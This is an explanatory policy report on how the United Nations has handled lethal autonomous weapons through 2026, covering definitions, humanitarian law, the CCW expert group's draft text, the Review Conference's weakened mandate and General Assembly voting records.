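# Autonomous weapons and civilian AI governance at the United Nations

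## What autonomous weapons are and which UN bodies deal with them

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have argued about them at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Civilian artificial intelligence has its own, newer UN bodies, whose mandates cover only what UN texts call the "non-military domain".

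### How such a weapon works

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict and wants a treaty on these weapons, describes how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and sensor readings then trigger the use of force. The weapon matches heat, shape, speed or radar emissions against a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The user therefore does not choose the particular object that the weapon hits, and cannot say exactly when or where it will strike.

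A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. Landmines do, and the ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its autopilot, because a person picks the target and fires. Decision-support systems, which analyze intelligence and recommend targets to an officer, also fall outside the definition because the officer still orders the strike.

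The loitering munition is a useful test case. It is a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target. Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars.

1. Before the mission, people write the target profile, in this case the emissions of one type of military radar.
2. A commander sets the search area and a time limit, then launches.
3. The munition circles while its software compares incoming signals with the profile.
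4. A signal matches, and the software selects its source as the target.
5. The munition dives and explodes.

People decide at the first two steps in every version of this weapon. The fourth step varies. If the software sends an image to an operator and waits for approval, a person chooses the target, and the munition is not operating autonomously. If the operator only watches and can call off the dive, the munition is operating autonomously, because the strike goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. If the munition has no radio link, the launch is the last human decision.

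Most of the diplomatic work on defining autonomous weapons has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which is open to all CCW states and has discussed these weapons since 2017. Its working definition, set out in the chair's evolving draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human set the target parameters, or if it only damages objects.

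In September 2026 the chair explained how to read the final version, according to a United Nations transcript. A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so a munition with both an approval mode and a fully automatic mode counts as autonomous. The chair said a weapon falls outside the definition if officers have identified a particular enemy formation and send the munition against it, but inside if they enter a class of vehicle and leave the munition to find examples. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to draft wording that would have excluded a weapon only if people also determined the moment of engagement. It argued that the critical judgement is over once a person has chosen the target. The stricter wording might have covered a munition that searches for one known missile launcher and strikes whenever the launcher appears.

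The wording of the definition determines which weapons a future treaty would cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to include the word "identify" because they feared that a looser definition would cover guided missiles, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Others, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thought that "select" already included "identify". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon.

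### What is in use in 2026

Most well-documented autonomous weapons are defensive. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and armoured vehicles carry active protection systems against rockets and similar threats. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them far less carefully. The ICRC also lists certain loitering munitions among the weapons already in use that are autonomous or have an autonomous mode, and it sees militaries widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons.

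Evidence about offensive drones is thinner. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried in The Express Tribune, states that countries are already using weapons that select and strike targets by themselves, but the defensive systems alone are enough to make that true. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That remains a campaigners' claim. A manufacturer's statement that its drone can attack unaided is even weaker evidence, since it describes a capability and doesn't show whether any army has used it.

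Much of the public debate about AI in Gaza and Ukraine concerns decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. The SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) connects the reported uses there with growing diplomatic interest in these systems. It cites a Guardian report that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. Such a list can influence thousands of strikes even if no autonomous weapons are used.

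### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no rules written for autonomous weapons apart from those on mines, but the expert group agrees that the law's general rules apply in full. Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

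A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition has to apply these rules without knowing which radar it will hit. The first edition of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) concludes that, before activation, the commander must therefore judge every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes.

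This may be manageable for military radars. Lawyers call them military objectives "by nature", so their status rarely changes, and few civilian objects resemble them. But the profile of a utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over also fits the trucks of fleeing civilians, and the right truck may have returned to civilian work before the munition finds it. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor, and a wounded fighter gains protection within seconds.

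Proportionality also depends on who is near the target. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh several radar strikes as parts of one attack on an air-defence system, provided that the attack has defined limits. Unrelated strikes each need their own justification. The duty of precaution can rule out the munition if another available weapon would let a person stop the strike or warn civilians first.

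Some weapons are always unlawful because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. The ICRC includes autonomous weapons whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapons do. The concern is greater when the software keeps learning after launch.

Several governments dispute parts of this reading. Palayer and Bruun report that Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed categorical limits, such as a rule against targeting people, arguing that legality depends on context. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

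### Weapons reviews and human control

In a weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon can comply with international law before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires every state that has joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. The reviewer has to predict how the weapon will behave in its expected use, which is difficult if its makers cannot explain its output. The ICRC thinks a new review is needed if the way the system selects or attacks targets changes, including through machine learning.

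A weakness of reviews as an international safeguard is that each state conducts its own and interprets the law in its own way, so two ministries could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. The GGE on LAWS draft encouraged only a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

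The argument over human control is about how much a person must know and be able to do while the weapon operates. Some states have long demanded "meaningful human control". Others answered that the necessary involvement varies, and a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea does seem to need less of it than a drone over a town. The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the December 2025 draft it came with practical measures:

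- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the software without human intervention
- a means of deactivating the weapon in time, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism

In the radar example, most of this control takes place at step two, before anything flies.

Most states endorsed the phrase, but they disagree about its legal weight. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control, while the United States regards such control as useful guidance for obeying the law. A treaty requiring human control would spell out an existing duty if Austria is right, but create a new one if the United States is right, and a government can refuse a new duty by not joining the treaty.

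### The two-tier approach

Most proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland described the approach's "essential logic" as clear prohibitions and effective regulation. Support for the approach has grown, partly because anyone can support it without taking a position on which weapons belong in which tier.

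A narrow first tier would ban only weapons that no one could use lawfully, which are already illegal. The ICRC wants a wider first tier that also bans autonomous weapons that target people. Under its second tier, the remaining weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, only where no civilians are present, and only under effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a further reason for the ban on targeting people: police forces and armed groups could acquire such weapons once they exist. In the paper, the ICRC also regrets that the group's draft contained neither that ban nor the limit to military objectives by nature.

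The ICRC's model is the regulation of landmines. CCW states restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements such as fencing and limits on how long a mine stays live. A large majority of states then concluded that precautions were not enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The comparison is fair, but states banned anti-personnel mines after decades of civilian casualties, whereas most of the evidence on autonomous drones is still a forecast.

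### Who decides what at the United Nations

| Forum | Subject | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW, including the expert group and Review Conference | Autonomous weapons, mainly under humanitarian law | Consensus | A protocol binds the states that join it; expert reports bind nobody |
| General Assembly, through its First Committee | Any aspect of autonomous weapons and military AI | Majority vote | Resolutions are recommendations to states |
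| Secretary-General | Any of these subjects | Acts alone or at the Assembly's request | None; can report and urge |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Non-military AI | Expert reports and open discussion | None |

The CCW is a framework, and its protocols contain the weapons rules. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, for instance, and Protocol IV banned blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of another protocol. The expert group can draft one only if its mandate allows it. A mandate is the agreed instruction that sets out what a UN body may discuss, draft or negotiate. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 allowed it to formulate "elements of an instrument" but left open whether that instrument would be binding. Member states set new mandates at their meetings, above all at the Review Conference, which takes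 place about every five years and last met in November 2026.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News notes. The advantage of this rule is that Russia, China and the United States all take part, and any agreement has their consent. But it also gives the most reluctant of them control over the content.

In the General Assembly, draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and then to the full membership. No state has a veto. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, and either could have blocked it alone in the CCW. The Assembly can also address policing, human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups, which fit poorly into a convention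 on the conduct of war. But its resolutions are not binding, even on states that vote for them.

Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues say this option is open for autonomous weapons, although most states still preferred the CCW in 2025.

The Secretary-General can speak in all these forums but cannot vote. In 2024, António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Security Council could in principle issue binding decisions, but it used its formal meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025 only to exchange views.

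None of these bodies covers military decision-support systems. The expert group's definition excludes them, and the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may not address military tools. The General Assembly has opened a separate discussion of military AI that can cover them, starting with three days of informal exchanges scheduled for June 2026 in Geneva.

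## The Geneva expert group and the 2026 Review Conference

### From informal talks to a drafting mandate

CCW states took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the expert group, which began work in 2017.

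In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. Two of them appear in every later draft: humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the group gave more practical advice in May 2023, concluding that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

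In November 2023, CCW states gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An element is a passage that could go into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept the mandate. They put off their dispute until the mandate ran out in 2026.

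The group met formally for 30 days over those three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In 2024 he introduced the rolling text, a draft he revised after each round of talks. By September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A year later Human Rights Watch (2026), which also campaigns for a treaty, counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128.

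Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might fail to reach consensus because states still disagreed about how to define these weapons and about human control. The states did reach consensus, after removing much of what they disagreed about.

### The rolling text, part by part

The version of 18 December 2025 has five parts. All of it was provisional, and no part would count as agreed until states had agreed on everything.

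Part I contains the working definition, which uses the verbs "identify, select, and engage". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that in den Bosch's team restored "identify", which was missing from an earlier version, and dropped a definition of "lethal". The core of the definition was unchanged in the June 2026 version, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). States also kept the option of excluding certain types of weapon later.

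Part II restates general law. Legal duties fall on states and people, never on machines. If no treaty covers a case, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants.

The prohibitions come at the start of Part III. States may not use autonomous weapons

- that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason
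- if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances
- to attack civilians or civilian objects.

States also must not make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Most of this repeats existing law. The rule on effects has the most practical force because it depends on circumstances and can prohibit a munition in one place but allow it in another. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep all these prohibitions and singled out the rule on effects.

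The rest of Part III regulates the weapons that remain. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but says only that states "should" take the measures to achieve it. Besides the limits on targets, time and area described earlier, a person in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". States should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the limit to military objects would rule out attacks on people, but a recommendation in a sub-paragraph is much weaker than the ban the ICRC wants.

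Under Part IV, states should review a weapon's legality before deploying it and again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. They should also test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, and take steps against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Part V, on accountability, requires states to hold individuals responsible, suppress violations, and have effective procedures for investigating incidents. These procedures are internal, and Part V does not provide for international inspectors or for any outside body to examine a strike.

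### What states cut in September 2026

The text was still changing the day before the session was due to end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text from 5 June, a draft final report from 7 July and a revision from 3 September. On the last day, 4 September, delegates "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. They finished in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption is 4 September.

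Several provisions of the December draft did not survive.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report | Who described the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference | Human Rights Watch, Panama |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference | Human Rights Watch |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only | Human Rights Watch |
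| Modified weapons | New review after significant changes | Left for later talks | France, United States |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | None of significance without human intervention | Left for later talks | France |

Human Rights Watch also says that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. None of these words is in the December draft, so supporters must have had them added in 2026, only months before they were removed.

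The most detailed account of who wanted the cuts comes from The Washington Post, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026) summarised it for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. According to that summary, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text on the last day in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each side brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that the deletions included a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. All three articles relay the Post's report, so they count as one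 source.

Governments' statements support part of this account. A week later, Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", according to the United Nations transcript, but did not name them. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States. The American delegation described some of the same gaps as questions on which the group had needed more time.

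The American position is complicated by the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2023 under President Biden, which according to 谭's article has several requirements similar to those deleted in Geneva. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September. Washington may simply have been unwilling to make international commitments on a policy it was still rewriting.

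The surviving text still contains more than the group had agreed on before. It includes a shared definition, a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a statement that compliance requires human involvement. But the wording on human involvement seems to have changed. American and Turkish delegates spoke of "control and human judgment", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

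Before the adoption, Türkiye also said that it understood every "must" in the text as a duty that a state already had, and that it did not accept the report as a basis for a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### Whether existing law is enough

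States disagree about whether the general rules of humanitarian law, which each government applies through its own weapons reviews, give enough protection.

Russia, which sees no reason for new restrictions, told the September preparatory meeting that human control was "an important element" in obeying the law. It also said that states should decide for themselves what form that control takes, and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions".

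The United States was more guarded and did not tell the meeting that existing law was complete. It wanted the group to spend several more years "elaborating and clarifying how IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply", with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that both countries would prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

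This position has a reasonable argument behind it. General rules cover weapons nobody has invented yet, and an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whatever weapon is used. A ban written for the technology of 2026 could miss later dangers or block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

Austria argued that without "legal clarity" there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law. It said that only negotiations with a clear aim, not further discussion, would resolve the open issues. Panama wanted a protocol with prohibitions and specific regulations. Switzerland also aimed for a binding instrument but would accept one that combined legal and political commitments. France thought the next mandate could be for negotiations but would accept whatever commanded consensus. In August the UN and the Red Cross had jointly called for urgent rules. The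 ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, wanted them to be legally binding, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The American statement is good evidence for Austria's premise. After three years, the group had not agreed on how some existing rules apply or on when a modified weapon needs a new review, and until it does, each defence ministry will answer these questions alone. That shows a need for common interpretation, which detailed guidelines could also meet if armies followed them. A treaty would add an obligation, but only for the states that joined. To justify new prohibitions, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, supporters must also argue that some uses are too dangerous or degrading even when they are arguably legal.

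In a short statement in September, China neither asked for a treaty nor rejected one, so that statement places it in neither camp. China welcomed the report, supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the convention, and called for a mutually acceptable mandate.

India regarded the agreed elements as "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted time for the group "to continue deliberations", including on how states apply the elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technologies, hindering legitimate research, or creating parallel sets of rules in other forums. Lex International, a Geneva group that campaigns for a treaty, counted India among the main opponents of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Citizen Digital. India's own wording is milder than that,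 but it did ask for more deliberation.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference had to decide what the group would do after 2026. In early October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, circulated a slower version, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

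The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. The closest account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, so he is an advocate as well as a reporter. He reports that early in the week, before the drafts began to change, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline.

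| Date | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
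| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Each change of wording removed a commitment. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" meant that the delegates were no longer discussing a mandate for a treaty, because an instrument need not be one. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" let Russia agree to work on a text without agreeing to negotiate one.

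Other accounts confirm the outcome. The ABC News agency report includes the word "elaborate" and the 2028 date, and reports no commitment to binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, announcing a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument". States left the question of legal force to a future recommendation by the expert group, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The account of the steps leading to this outcome relies on Løvold alone because the meetings were closed, and what he says about Russia's instructions is corridor talk.

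Ziegler blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the final objections he describes were all Russian. The Swiss report he quotes does name the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, and says that nearly 100 countries were in favour. Under the consensus rule, one state's objection is enough, so another that wants the same result can stay quiet.

The rule also favoured whichever side minded failure less. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and without agreement the CCW would have had nobody working on the subject. The treaty's supporters would have lost the forum in which they had spent a decade, while its opponents would have lost only a place for discussion. Russia did value the forum, and had warned in September that taking the issue elsewhere would be "counterproductive", which helps to explain why it accepted any mandate at all. Some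 treaty supporters valued the forum less than they once had. Panama had said beforehand that if the new mandate only repeated the old one, the group should meet for no more than five days.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

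Both verdicts are fair because they rest on different comparisons. Under the 2023 mandate, the group could formulate only elements of an instrument, whereas now it has to produce the instrument itself by a set date. But the treaty's supporters lost the protocol, the negotiations and the mention of prohibitions that Schialer's draft had included. They will have to ask for all three again by 2028, and any one of the 128 parties will be able to refuse.

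## General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline

### What Guterres asked for

António Guterres first set the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. He recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. This is known as the two-tier approach. The first tier, prohibition, is narrow if a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned.

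On 5 October 2023 the Secretary-General repeated the deadline in a joint appeal with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. According to the trade publication Computer Weekly, they urged world leaders to start negotiating an instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to conclude the negotiations by 2026.

In both documents, 2026 was the date for a finished treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations". A year later, in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), it noted his calls "to commence negotiations". Neither passage includes a date, and anyone who read only the second could think that he had merely wanted talks to begin.

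By November 2026, Guterres was asking for less. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged states, in a video message to that month's Review Conference, to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. The conference gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument of unspecified legal force. States have neither concluded a treaty nor begun to negotiate one, so they have missed the deadline on either reading. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to set another date.

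### What the Assembly ordered

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023. It built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in the First Committee the year before. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them in 2024, which he did in A/79/88. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* adds that he was also asked to invite the views of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The resolution did not call for negotiations, but Russia still voted against it, arguing that the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

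Resolution 79/62, of 2 December 2024, went a little further. It ordered two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, the ICRC, civil society and industry. About a third of the UN's 193 members do not belong to the CCW, and the consultations allowed them to take part. The consultations could also cover ethics and human rights, which get little time at the CCW's meetings in Geneva. But the Assembly required them to support the expert group's mandate and to consider the report "in full complementarity" with it. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames a few "highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the resolution.

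Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) described the consultations as a new forum. Delegations from 96 states attended the two-day meeting in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia later dismissed it as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. Attendance by half the UN's membership is not negligible, but the Assembly did not mandate another round, and on that point Russia's description is hard to dispute.

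In resolution 80/57, of 1 December 2025, the Assembly returned the work to the CCW in Geneva, calling on CCW states to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold further exchanges, without specifying their form or place, and put the subject on its 2026 agenda. It also noted the Secretary-General's remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". It did not ask him for a new report or call a meeting.

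The expert group completed its elements in September 2026, so CCW states fulfilled the first half of that request. The Review Conference then declined to open the negotiations that were supposed to follow.

By the end of October 2026, before the conference met, the First Committee had backed a fourth text with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly must then vote on whether to adopt the text. In 2024 and 2025, it held the corresponding vote on 1 or 2 December.

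### How states voted

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164 for, 5 against | 152 for |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions |

Comparing a committee vote with a plenary vote is misleading. From 2023 to 2024, support fell by three votes in the committee and rose by 14 in the full Assembly. Much of this change comes from differences in attendance. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* traces the five votes that the 2024 plenary added to that year's committee total to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, none of which is central to the dispute.

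The six states that voted against the 2025 resolution in the plenary were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. India and Mali voted against the first resolution in committee in 2023 but for the 2025 one. Their positions may have changed less than their votes did, because the later text relied much more heavily on the CCW, the forum India prefers.

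The First Committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 text, and the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted. The United States supported seven of them, including paragraphs on the risk of an arms race and on the law that applies. It opposed the other four:

- the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations
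- the paragraph welcoming the New York consultations, which no other state opposed
- the request to complete the elements with a view to negotiations
- the decision to take up the subject again in 2026.

The United States thus accepted most of the Assembly's description of the problem, but rejected anything that pointed towards a treaty or kept the subject in the Assembly.

The same record shows that some of the support was weak. Japan and South Korea voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on both paragraphs that mentioned negotiations. India supported the paragraph on the Secretary-General's calls and abstained on the request to the CCW. China abstained on all eleven paragraphs. The request to the CCW received 135 votes in favour, and the whole text received 156. Absences may explain part of that gap, because 16 fewer states took part in the paragraph vote.

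### The separate resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a second series of Assembly resolutions, on "artificial intelligence in the military domain". The first, 79/239, was adopted on 24 December 2024, and the second, 80/58, a year later. They cover much more than weapons, including the decision-support systems that the expert group's definition leaves out. The sponsors want states to discuss the benefits of military AI as well as its dangers.

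In the session recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate proposed "a gradual step by step approach" and said that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. The main addition in 2025 was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to states, researchers, campaigners and companies. The UN secretariat put the cost at about $78,000. The only output the Assembly required was a factual summary, which the UN's disarmament office was to write for the First Committee that autumn. The summary would record what delegations said without committing them to anything.

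The United States voted against even this second resolution, though it had voted for the 2024 one, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, while China voted in favour in the committee.

Directly after the committee vote, the American delegate said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also cited the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and welcomed talks with other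 countries outside the UN.

These objections concern what the resolution might lead to, since the text itself created only a three-day discussion. Both the proposed meeting and the government in Washington had changed since 2024, and the delegate's explanation is mostly about the change of government. Klare connects it with President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The United States told the committee that human rights law was not relevant to military AI, which fits badly with its vote the same day for the paragraph affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

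Russia, by contrast, argued that the resolution promoted a Western idea of "responsible use", based on criteria unknown to humanitarian law, and exaggerated the risks of a technology that could reduce errors. It added that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Some supporters shared part of this criticism. Mexico voted in favour but objected that a small group of like-minded countries had decided what counted as responsible before the membership had discussed it. Mexico and Egypt wanted stronger wording on human control, and Egypt thought the text should not treat opportunities as equal to risks.

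A third resolution from the same session demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Only 118 states voted for it, with 9 against and 44 abstaining. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, although both had voted for the texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, at least in committee. Those texts won large majorities partly because they require little of states.

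### Whether to leave the CCW

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the consensus rule. The General Assembly can convene a negotiating conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states can also organise their own conferences, as they did for landmines and, in the Oslo Process, for cluster munitions.

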